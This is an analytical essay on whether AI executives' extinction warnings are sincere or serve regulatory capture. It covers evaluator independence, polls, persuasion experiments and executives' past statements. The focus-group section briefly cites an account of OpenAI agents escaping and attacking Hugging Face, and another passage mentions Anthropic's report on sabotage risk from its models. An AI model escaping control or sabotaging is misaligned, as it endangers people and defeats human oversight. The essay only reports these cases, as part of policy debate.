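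Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its people have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges admires the candor but says METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for accountants, who generally may not audit someone they have dated or lived with.

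Anthropic has answered some of these objections. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially, and that METR will publish its results. METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for evaluating them. In 2025, METR publicly disputed parts of the reasoning in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, though it accepted the overall conclusion.

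According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, and Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings before publication. Some redaction is reasonable, since a report could reveal how to misuse a model. But Anthropic also has a say in which findings are too sensitive to publish, which is another weakness because the report may embarrass the company.

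Anthropic also pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that when the company announced this, it said that pooled or government funding would be better and that no standards for such evaluations exist yet. The admission is to Anthropic's credit, and it supports Karpf's argument. A company-funded evaluator can find problems that outsiders would otherwise not hear about, but only a government could force Anthropic to fix those problems or to keep an evaluator it no longer wanted.

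### Whether capture would be a sensible plan

Alexander's essay also cites as evidence the early statements of company leaders and the fears of experts outside the companies. His specific objection to the capture story is that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb".

Warning of catastrophe to shape regulation would be a very risky way to gain an advantage over competitors. A company that persuades politicians that its product could kill everyone can't control how they respond. They might write a rule with a threshold that suits the company, or they might try to stop development altogether, as Sanders wanted to. Export controls had already forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5. The strategy would also do little to exclude Anthropic's strongest competitors, OpenAI and Google, which could easily afford to comply. A company that wanted only to protect its profits could ask for fewer rules without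 alarming anyone, as Meta did.

All this makes a deliberate plot less likely, but companies do sometimes adopt foolish plans. More importantly, capture doesn't require a plot. In Yandle's story, the Baptists sincerely support the ban on Sunday liquor sales, and the bootleggers still profit from it. Thomas Metcalf's *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), in the journal *AI & Society*, warns that safety rules are vulnerable to capture even when the danger is real. The danger of oil rig explosions was real, yet the Minerals Management Service still served the drillers. A real danger may even make capture easier, because the people who understand it best tend to work for the companies and politicians find it hard to vote against safety.

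Regulatory capture would be worst for the people who take the warnings most seriously. Weak inspections could reassure the public while letting a dangerous model through. In a LessWrong discussion titled *AI regulation is unsafe*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote that people who want rules against existential risk had not thought very much about how capture might make that risk harder to reduce. Someone can therefore believe Hubinger's forecast and still object to letting Anthropic design the rules.

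In *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, the economist Cowen (2026) agrees with his co-blogger Alex Tabarrok that the standard capture model does not apply. He thinks Amodei, Altman and Musk each sincerely believe that the world would be safest if their own company won the race, so each has both selfish and altruistic reasons to try to win. He advises readers to watch spending on computing power, which was still rising as talk of a pause increased. This spending is good evidence that the companies intend to keep competing, but it cannot rule out regulatory capture as a secondary aim, because a company that wants to win might also welcome a rule that slowed its rivals.

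### Which measures fit the claim

Disclosure laws with a revenue threshold, such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, don't fit the claim well. They regulate the companies accused of wanting them, exempt small developers, and cost the large ones too little to change which companies succeed. SB 1047 could have given developers of closed models an advantage over those who publish their models' weights, as Ng feared. Yet OpenAI and Google, whose leading models were closed, opposed it, as did Meta.

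Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing fits the claim better, because it sets its threshold by computing power. A new developer with billions from investors and no revenue would escape the RAISE Act's main duties but would have to pass the tests. It would have less practice with them than Anthropic and would earn nothing while it waited for approval. The proposal also carries a risk for Anthropic, since a government could block Claude. Whether it protected incumbents would depend on details that legislators could control, such as review deadlines and public funding for the testers.

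Export controls on advanced chips, which Anthropic has long supported, raise rivals' costs almost by definition. Chinese developers pay more for computing or go without, and American ones face less competition. Amodei defends the controls on grounds of safety and national security, but American developers benefit commercially whether or not he is right.

An agreement among AI companies to slow down would resemble a cartel, in which competitors agree to produce less. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) accuses the companies of wanting antitrust law suspended so that they can form one. Looser arrangements could also help them coordinate. An article in Reason warns that companies in regulatory "sandboxes", where they try out new products under official supervision, could learn what their competitors are developing while "government referees look on".

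Whether a limit would benefit the leading company depends on the kind of limit. If every company had to improve its models more slowly, the leader would stay ahead and could keep charging for the best product. If nobody could exceed a fixed level of capability, the other companies would catch up and the leader would lose that advantage. Karpf thinks Anthropic is winning the race, so it has more to gain from a limit on the pace of improvement than from a limit on capability.

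## What extinction warnings do to public attention and trust

Critics who study AI's present harms have argued since 2023 that extinction warnings could influence regulation, even without any lobbying, by taking up the time that legislators and reporters have for AI. Other critics, including some who fear extinction, say the warnings alienate people, reduce public trust or encourage violence. These claims are about the warnings' effects, so they could be true even if everyone giving the warnings is sincere and the danger is real.

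### The charge of crowding out

On 31 March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell responded to the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a six-month pause, which had cited "Stochastic Parrots", their 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks on synthetic media, but wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these and steered discussion toward imagined "powerful digital minds", according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They wrote in the DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the harms of AI "are real and present" and come from the people and corporations that use it. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*,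 that ignoring those harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

Other critics said extinction warnings divert government attention from current harms. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute said the focus on hypothetical risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need", as quoted in AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna and Bender listed harms they thought regulators were missing, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that underpays workers. They accused corporate labs of publishing research that would "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios".

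AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated decisions in Europe, blames this crowding out on the habit of multiplying a disaster's size by its probability (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*). A 1 percent chance of losing a trillion future lives comes to ten billion expected deaths, more than the number of people now alive. Someone who reasons this way, the paper argues, can never treat discrimination as comparably important. It adds that extinction is a convenient risk for companies to discuss, because their profits are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't.

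Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the tobacco industry. In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril thinks AI executives have a new strategy, which is to talk about enormous future harm instead of casting doubt on present harm. In his view, this makes present harm look small and makes the people building AI look like the only ones able to prevent disaster. He cites the timing as evidence. An American government document from 2016 and a European one from 2021 did not list the collapse of society among AI's risks. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the industry leaders' statement on extinction, and moments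 later praised voluntary rules that the companies had designed.

Lawsuits exposed internal papers showing what the cigarette companies had planned. Kayser-Bril has no similar evidence, and he thinks AI executives more likely noticed how well the story worked than plotted together. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is also a simpler explanation for the timing, because it made officials reconsider what AI might do. Kayser-Bril writes that von der Leyen soon pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act, but the law adopted in 2024 still covered AI in hiring, lending and policing, and lawmakers postponed those duties only in 2026.

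The charge that extinction warnings distract from present harms depends on the assumption that people have a roughly fixed amount of attention for AI, so that attention to extinction reduces attention to present harms rather than to unrelated topics. Frightening stories might also increase the total, if some people who read about extinction went on to read about present harms such as deepfakes.

### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

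Political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about existential risk distract people from AI's immediate harms. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The February experiment had 3,000 American participants, the May experiment had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June experiment had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice, and the researchers balanced each sample by gender and political ideology.

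Participants in each experiment saw five headlines, each with a short lead text, except for a control group that saw none. One group read only about existential threats, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and another about AI's benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not tone.

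Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows how the answers of people who had read about existential threats differed from those of the control group. An asterisk marks differences that remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses.

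| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| The same (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability of immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| The same (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |

If extinction stories distracted people from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen. Only one rating fell, in May, and the drop narrowly missed significance after the correction. There was no such drop in June, although by a rough calculation the June figures are still compatible with a fall of about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. Participants also rated existential harm as less likely than immediate harm, and AI as less capable of causing it.

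This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs, at least for the next few minutes. It is weaker evidence about the effect of months of coverage. Participants could also rate every danger a nine, whereas someone with one evening free to write to a legislator has to choose between them. The earlier experiments included rankings and a petition, but Hoes and Gilardi based their published conclusion on the ratings.

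Some readers drew stronger conclusions from the study than it supports. A LessWrong post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, concluded that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich's news service that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" take attention away from present problems. Myers West, Hanna and Bender were talking about regulators, and a review of research on human-like descriptions of AI, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), judges that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

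### Legislators, donors and the news

The evidence on institutions is more limited. Legislators are still working on present harms, which were the subject of many state AI bills in 2025. A committee of Britain's House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears of apocalypse must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

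Loi and colleagues point to a more specific route of influence, a fellowship run by Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism. In 2022 the fellowship placed a policy specialist with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later organized the Senate's AI forums with three other senators. This gave the foundation's ideas a way into Congress, but only one of the nine forums was about doomsday scenarios. Others covered jobs, elections, privacy and copyright.

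The critics have a better example in the British government's November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, which concentrated on the dangers of the most advanced models. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay defending attention to existential risk, notes that the issue had by then reached the White House and 10 Downing Street. Officials could have spent the time they gave to catastrophe on something else, but nobody can say whether they would have spent it on wage theft.

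The same difficulty applies to funding. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy gave $336 million to AI safety research. A donor worried about extinction might otherwise have paid for pandemic prevention, in which case bias researchers lost nothing. The charge that funding was diverted is more plausible for public money, because a government that pays for research on controlling superhuman AI may have less left for auditing the software that decides welfare claims.

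Internet searches suggest that more than two years of extinction warnings did not stop the public from noticing a present harm. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after the famous statements of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

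People who want light regulation also say that extinction gets too much attention. In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) use "technopanic" for an intense public, political and academic reaction to a new technology. They describe a contest among headline writers that peaked in June 2023 with a *Time* cover reading "THE END OF HUMANITY". They think such language pushes policymakers to adopt strict rules that would stop useful inventions, whereas Kayser-Bril thinks it helps companies escape rules. Both could be right about different laws, but the same warning can't have been the main cause of both too much regulation and too little.

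Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors also list signs of a technopanic, such as quasi-religious language, repeated references to *The Terminator* and calls for sweeping controls. These signs are good enough for spotting overheated writing, but not for telling whether a warning is false, because a person can describe a real danger in sensational language.

### What polls find

Polls on AI and extinction give very different answers depending on the question.

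| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2024 | Name the three likeliest causes of human extinction in the next 100 years | 9% named AI |
| United States, 2023 | Is extinction caused by AI at least moderately likely within 10 years? | 9% said yes |
| United States, 2023 (same poll) | Within 50 years? | 22% said yes |
| YouGov, United States, 2023 | Will AI lead to human extinction? | 17% said "very likely", 27% "somewhat likely" |

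The British figure comes from Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), which asked people to name risks without giving them a list. Far more people named climate change (58 percent), nuclear weapons (42 percent) or pandemics (37 percent) than AI. The American results appear in *Effective AI Outreach*. In the poll where 22 percent thought extinction moderately likely within 50 years, fewer than 10 percent said they worried a lot about AI in daily life. Many people apparently believe AI might kill everyone but don't worry much about it day to day.

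The gap extends beyond AI. In *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, Americans gave a median estimate of 5 percent for human extinction from any cause this century, and said that preventing it deserved much more of society's resources. All these polls predate Coxon's resignation, so they can't show how the September 2026 warnings affected opinion.

### When fear persuades

Psychologists have studied frightening messages, which they call fear appeals, since the 1950s, mostly in health campaigns. Kim Witte, a communication researcher, proposed an influential model in 1992. In it, a person who hears a warning first judges how bad the threat would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If the threat seems trivial, they ignore the message. If it seems serious, they become afraid and consider whether they can do anything effective about it. If they think they can, they try to reduce the danger,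 for instance by booking a medical test. Otherwise, they try to reduce their fear by avoiding the subject or deciding that someone is manipulating them.

*Appealing to Fear* (Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 248 samples, with more than 27,000 people. On average, frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behavior in the direction the sender wanted. The effect was fairly small, at 0.29 standard deviations, which means that a random person who received the frightening message would be more persuaded than a random person who received a milder message or none about 58 percent of the time. Messages worked better when they told people what to do and that they could do it. The researchers found no conditions under which fear appeals backfired, which counts against the claim that alarm generally makes people do the opposite of what the sender wants.

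Warnings about AI differ from an anti-smoking campaign in the part of Witte's model that concerns action, because a smoker can quit but most people can't align a superintelligence themselves. Forlini's complaint that Coxon frightened people without telling them what to do fits the model. A very high p(doom) makes the problem worse, because someone who hears that extinction is nearly certain may see no point in helping. Advocates can instead suggest political action, such as supporting a bill, but listeners have to believe that one more supporter matters.

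Strong feeling doesn't always lead to action either. In a climate experiment, *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), participants read letters written as if by people in the future. The letters stirred feelings but did not make readers more willing to act, even when the letter was presented as coming from their own child. The researchers tentatively suggested that showing several contrasting futures in one message made the good ones seem less achievable. If so, essays that describe both cures and catastrophe may have a similar problem.

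### Tests of AI warnings

Warnings about AI change what people think, at least briefly. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked 97 people for their views before and after they read excerpts from three published articles on the dangers of AI, one of which compared its power to that of nuclear weapons. Their views shifted substantially. The main experiment, with 718 other people, used neutral articles about AI and compared human-like wording, such as saying that models "think", with plainer wording. The choice of wording had little or no effect, much less than the warnings had.

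Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people before and after a Harvard event about a book by Soares and Yudkowsky. Among the 89 who completed both surveys, the median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development was 70 percent after the event. This is weak evidence about the wider public because the respondents chose to attend and one of the two researchers co-wrote the book.

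Getting people to act is harder. Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, participants chose the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

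Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to relate to a disaster unlike anything they have lived through. The experiment did not test these explanations. It also cannot show that a message backfired, because forced choices only rank messages against each other. A warning about extinction could make everyone a little more willing to sign a petition and still rank last, behind one about children.

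*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a randomized trial with 3,467 adults that the British group Social Change Lab reported in March 2026. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. These scores compare the topics with each other and aren't percentages of people persuaded. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, which may explain why environmental harm scored highest, since a polluting data center has a specific owner and location.

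A few months later the consultancy Engagious tested longer scripts on focus groups of liberals and conservatives, who recorded their reactions on dials. The July script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found these fairly convincing but conservatives did not. In August the consultants replaced the executives' warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped and attacked Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. People who had earlier dismissed catastrophe as fearmongering then found it plausible.

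The consultants also changed other parts of the script between rounds and published no sample size or scores, so it's hard to know how much the incident contributed. Their finding still counts against the idea that executives' warnings are especially persuasive. Participants also didn't believe the script's opponents, who promised miraculous gains in health, food and wealth. In July, participants supported the proposed safety rules whether or not they feared catastrophe.

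### Leaving extinction until later

Results like these have led some safety advocates to recommend opening with something other than extinction. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by a technology founder new to the field, argues that the subject is important but a poor way to build public pressure. It contrasts the largest protest by the campaign group PauseAI, which drew about 300 people in London in February 2026, with a petition against a data center in a small Pennsylvania town, which collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The comparison is a little unfair, because marching through London takes more effort than signing a petition. Engagious similarly recommends beginning with jobs, children and privacy, moving on to the escaped models, and only then mentioning threats to humanity.

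The best choice may depend on the audience. The same post credits a three-person team at ControlAI, another campaign group, with using extinction risk to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to support safety measures. Legislators can do something about the danger, so under Witte's model they should respond better than the general public.

If safety campaigners followed this advice, they would bring more attention to present harms instead of crowding them out. But they would risk another kind of mistrust. Someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone but talks at the door about electricity bills is hiding the main reason for the visit, and a voter who found out later might reasonably feel used. Advocates can avoid this by choosing present harms they really care about and mentioning the larger fear before asking for a signature.

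### Crying wolf

People may also stop believing warnings they have heard many times. Research on tornadoes provides good evidence for this. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false alarms.

Unlike a tornado warning, which can be checked within the hour, most warnings about AI concern the next several years or decades. Humanity's survival so far doesn't refute them, but the public may count it against them anyway. Specific predictions that have already failed are a more legitimate reason for distrust. For example, OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 gave critics a reason to scoff seven years later, when Anthropic had much better grounds for withholding Mythos.

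*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years, but Trippenbach and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that it was holding steady at around 60 percent. Both draw on surveys by the Seismic Foundation, where some of the researchers in Trippenbach's team work. Differently worded questions might explain the gap, but neither figure can establish a trend until someone asks the same question repeatedly. Even a real decline would not show that extinction warnings caused it, since people were also getting used to chatbots.

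The speaker's reputation also matters. In the foundation's 2025 survey of five countries, 42 percent of people thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33 percent thought they did. Many listeners will therefore be inclined to distrust a warning from an AI executive. Safety groups have started looking for other messengers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described an event in Berkeley where people who usually make videos about romance novels or climate change got advice on explaining that rogue AI could wipe out humanity. Viewers should find them easier to trust because they have no AI model to sell. But viewers who learn that a campaign recruited a favorite video maker may trust both less.

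### The attack at Sam Altman's home

In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco and then tried to break into OpenAI's headquarters. Abrams (2026) reports in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* that the suspect had told podcast reporters that AI "would likely lead to the end of the human race". He also had a manifesto that described humanity's destruction by AI and listed AI executives to kill. If these reports are accurate, fear of extinction was at least part of how he explained himself.

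Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, argues that apocalyptic talk from industry leaders may be worsening a trend of violence against technology companies. She says people who expect the end of the world tolerate more risk and may feel that ordinary moral rules no longer apply, and she compares this with the apocalyptic beliefs of the Islamic State and some white supremacists. Her other main AI example is the Zizians, a small group on the edge of the rationalist movement linked to six deaths. This example is weaker than it first appears, because the dead included a landlord and a Border Patrol agent but no AI executives.

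The reports do not show whose words influenced the suspect in the Altman case. His fears could have come from executives, online forums or films, and other things in his life may have mattered more. The reports also can't show that calmer language would have stopped him. By the 2023 figures, more than 50 million American adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 50 years, and almost none of them have attacked anyone. Belief in the danger is clearly not enough to make a person violent, but with so many believers, even a tiny proportion could be dangerous.

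The journalist Jasmine Sun instead connects the Altman attack with populist anger at corporate elites who are gaining power and wealth at everyone else's expense, according to *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*. She groups it with a shooting at the home of a politician who had supported a data center. Her account fits the shooting better than the Altman attack, where the suspect's reported words were about extinction, so the attackers may have had different motives.

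Even if the warnings raised the risk of violence, they could still be true. Abrams accepts that AI leaders must be open about the dangers, and asks them to rely on facts instead of fear. This is sensible advice about style, but a warning can follow it and still be alarming. Hubinger's post was sober and contained no religious language, yet in it Hubinger put the chance that everyone would die at more than one in ten.

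Advocates have more control over what they recommend. Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors object to Yudkowsky's statement in *Time* that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He was proposing that states enforce an international agreement, not that individuals commit violence, but a frightened reader could miss the distinction. Speakers can make it explicit by condemning private violence and suggesting a lawful action people can take. According to Witte's model, suggesting such an action should also make the warning more persuasive.

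## Whether the people who warn believe what they say

A warning may be sincere whatever its effect on voters, lobbyists or customers. Outsiders cannot observe an executive's fear directly, so they have to infer it from what the executive says and does. Economists divide such evidence into cheap talk and costly signals. Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making, whether or not it is true. A costly signal is an act that reveals a belief because someone who did not hold it would lose too much by acting that way. In Michael Spence's classic example from 1973, a degree is evidence of an applicant's ability only if less able people find it harder to get one.

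### How far the evidence should move an observer

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising an opinion in the light of evidence, shows how much each kind is worth. In its odds form it reads:

*odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the evidence if the person believes ÷ chance of the evidence if the person doesn't)*

Suppose an observer thinks an executive is equally likely to believe or not believe that AI is dangerous, so the odds are 1 to 1. Suppose also that 80 percent of believers would warn the public, as would 40 percent of non-believers who stood to profit. Believers are then twice as likely to warn, so a warning moves the odds of belief to 2 to 1, or about 67 percent. An act that believers were fifteen times as likely to take would move the original odds to 15 to 1, or about 94 percent. The table applies the same method to other conduct, using invented percentages throughout.

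| What the executive does | Believers who would do it | Non-believers who would do it | Chance of belief, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns, when warning is profitable | 80% | 40% | 67% |
| Warns, when warning is bad for business | 80% | 10% | 89% |
| Gives up a fortune | 30% | 2% | 94% |
| Keeps the fortune | 70% | 98% | 42% |
| Keeps building AI | 60% | 95% | 39% |

The first two rows show that the strength of a warning as evidence of belief depends on whether warnings attract customers. If warnings put customers off, few non-believers would give them, so a warning is much better evidence that the speaker believes it. Critics who think danger is very effective advertising therefore have the most reason to doubt the speakers.

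Keeping the fortune is only weak evidence against belief, because most believers would keep it too. A cynic who starts out thinking there is a 10 percent chance that a speaker is sincere reaches only 18 percent after a profitable warning and about 63 percent after a great sacrifice. Two people who start from different estimates can therefore reason correctly from the same resignation and still disagree.

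All these figures measure belief, and sincere beliefs can be false. Robert Fitzpatrick, a retired New York transit worker, was so sure that Judgment Day would come on 21 May 2011 that he spent $140,000 of his savings on advertisements announcing it.

### What Amodei and Altman said before they ran AI companies

Statements people made before they had anything to sell were also easy to make, but the profit motive can't explain them. Alexander argues that the heads of AI companies were giving "the exact same warnings" before they had companies. This is about right for Altman but only partly right for Amodei.

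On 27 October 2013 Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, met Yudkowsky and others to discuss MIRI's strategy. MIRI (2014) recorded the conversation and published an edited, partly paraphrased transcript, so its exact wording is unreliable. Amodei argues against Yudkowsky in much of the 62-page transcript.

One of Yudkowsky's examples was an AI that learns to make people happy by making them smile. Once powerful enough, it covers the universe in smiling faces, because its goal had been smiles all along. In the full transcript of Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Amodei objected that an AI with a detailed understanding of people and such an absurdly crude goal would be very strangely written. He thought engineers could probably build a system that only answered questions, and that they could inspect its workings. He also suspected that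 many AIs capable of ending the world would first make crippling mistakes about how the world works. But he accepted that a highly intelligent AI could in principle pursue a worthless goal, such as making paperclips.

The transcript shows that Amodei, then a young scientist with no stake in the industry, took the danger seriously enough to debate it at length but thought MIRI had exaggerated it. This is good evidence that his interest in the subject began before he had a commercial reason to raise it, though his view then was different from the warning he gives now.

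By July 2017 Dario Amodei was a safety researcher at OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit funded by donations. In *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), he said he could see no reason in principle why an artificial general intelligence could not destroy humanity. He wanted people to take this seriously "as a tail risk", but rejected MIRI's view that it was the likely outcome. He thought there was perhaps a better than even chance that the way to make AI safe would become clear as the technology approached. He compared his work to installing a fire alarm, which is sensible even if the smoke usually comes from a barbecue. He was not trying to slow AI down, and he had "no interest in getting rich from AGI", since the meaning of money might change altogether.

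OpenAI's main donors included Musk, who was known for fearing AI, so a safety researcher there had some reason to sound worried. But a researcher trying to please such donors would be unlikely to volunteer that the gloomiest analyses were probably confused.

Since then Amodei's estimate has risen from a tail risk to one chance in four that things go really badly. His financial interest has also grown, and a skeptic could blame the change on that. A second interview from 2017 suggests another reason. *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, by the blogger jefftk (2017), summarizes Amodei's view that researchers were improving faster at building systems that predict and act than at specifying what those systems should aim for. The work on goals could catch up if AGI took a long time, but the risk would be much higher if AGI needed only extensions of existing methods and a lot of scaling.

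That is roughly what happened, so Amodei had said what would make him more afraid before it occurred, while he was earning a nonprofit salary. His reasoning about delay has also been consistent. He told Wiblin that extra time might achieve little if researchers could solve the hardest safety problems only in the last few years before AGI, and he made the same argument in September 2026 to explain why he wanted a slowdown now but not in 2023. The interviews are also awkward for him, because he went on to lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, which improved largely because they were bigger, and so helped bring about the condition he had called dangerous.

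Altman was blunter in February 2015, when he ran the start-up investor Y Combinator and had no AI company. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Altman (2015) called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He explained that it need not be malicious. It might destroy humanity for being in the way of its plans, much as people wash bacteria off their hands without wishing them harm. In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, he asked the American government and all others to regulate such systems, which he thought were probably decades away.

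Altman's 2015 posts about the dangers of AI would have been poor advertising for a product decades away. But three months later he proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" to Musk, according to court documents reported in The Standard's *Elon Musk trial against Sam Altman to reveal OpenAI power struggle*. Some skeptics suspect that he was already courting Musk, who was rich and feared AI, when he wrote the posts. The timing is consistent with that, but the posts also followed Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a widely read book that Altman recommended in the first post and that alarmed plenty of people with nothing to pitch. The posts are better evidence of what Altman believed in 2015 than of what he believes today, since by 2025 he was calling mandatory approval of new models "disastrous".

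### Private messages from the OpenAI lawsuit

In 2024 Musk sued OpenAI, which he had co-founded, accusing it of abandoning its nonprofit purpose. The case made years of private correspondence public.

In his May 2015 email, Altman told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought almost certainly not, and that someone other than Google should therefore do it first. That November he proposed bylaws requiring board approval before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Ilya Sutskever, the research director, wrote to the other founders in January 2016 that publishing everything could help someone unscrupulous build an unsafe AI, so OpenAI should become less open as the technology matured. He added that openness was the right strategy for recruitment for the time being.

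These people discussed the danger in private, away from customers and reporters, which is evidence against the idea that they made it up for publicity. But Altman's private messages to Musk could still have been a sales pitch, since he wanted Musk's money and his name. PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case* concludes that Altman appealed to Musk's fears, and that Musk, though changeable, seemed sincere at the time.

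Musk had less reason to pretend, since he was the one paying. In February 2016 he told co-founder Greg Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He mainly described a fear that the wrong people would control AI, not that AI would escape everyone's control. A decade later, according to Fortune (2026), he told the jury that AI "could kill us all" and traced OpenAI's origin to an insult from Google co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "specieist", meaning someone biased in favor of his own species. By then Musk had a lawsuit to win and an AI company of his own, so his testimony adds little to the evidence from the emails.

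Brockman's notes are the most revealing documents because he wrote them for himself. In September 2017 he asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He also worried that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" the economics (Fortune, 2026). Two months later, after he and Altman had assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, he wrote that he could not honestly claim to be committed to that. The Next Web's *Musk tried to settle the OpenAI case two days before trial* says he called the nonprofit mission "a lie". That slightly overstates it, since he was describing what the promise would amount to if OpenAI changed course within months. The judge cited the notes when she let the case go to trial.

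Alexander relays a story from *The New Yorker* that suggests the same thing. In 2017 Page Hedley, a policy adviser whom Amodei had hired, presented a plan for a coalition of AI developers to prevent an arms race. By Hedley's account, Brockman kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and win.

This shows that Brockman was thinking about money from early on, whatever OpenAI told the public about its mission. It doesn't show that he thought AI was safe, since a person can want a billion dollars and also fear extinction. A jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the jurors had to judge the founders' dealings with Musk, not their fears.

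### What people gave up by leaving

Resignations come closest to the costly signal in the worked example, though the sums are less certain than people often suggest.

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked departing staff to sign a promise not to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused. Alexander says this could have cost him $2 million, while press reports at the time gave about $1.7 million. OpenAI soon dropped the threat to take back shares, so he did not have to lose the money. His refusal is still a test of his belief because he took the risk before he knew OpenAI would drop the threat.

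How much Coxon gave up is harder to estimate. He left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. Alexander thinks he probably gave up millions, which is plausible for a pretraining researcher at a company worth about a trillion dollars, but Axios reports no figure. Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, so he has some financial interest, though the slowdown he wants would probably make those shares less valuable. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, credited him with acting on his beliefs at his own expense, but complained that he offered no documents or specific incidents. Her complaint is about whether he is right, which his sacrifice does not show.

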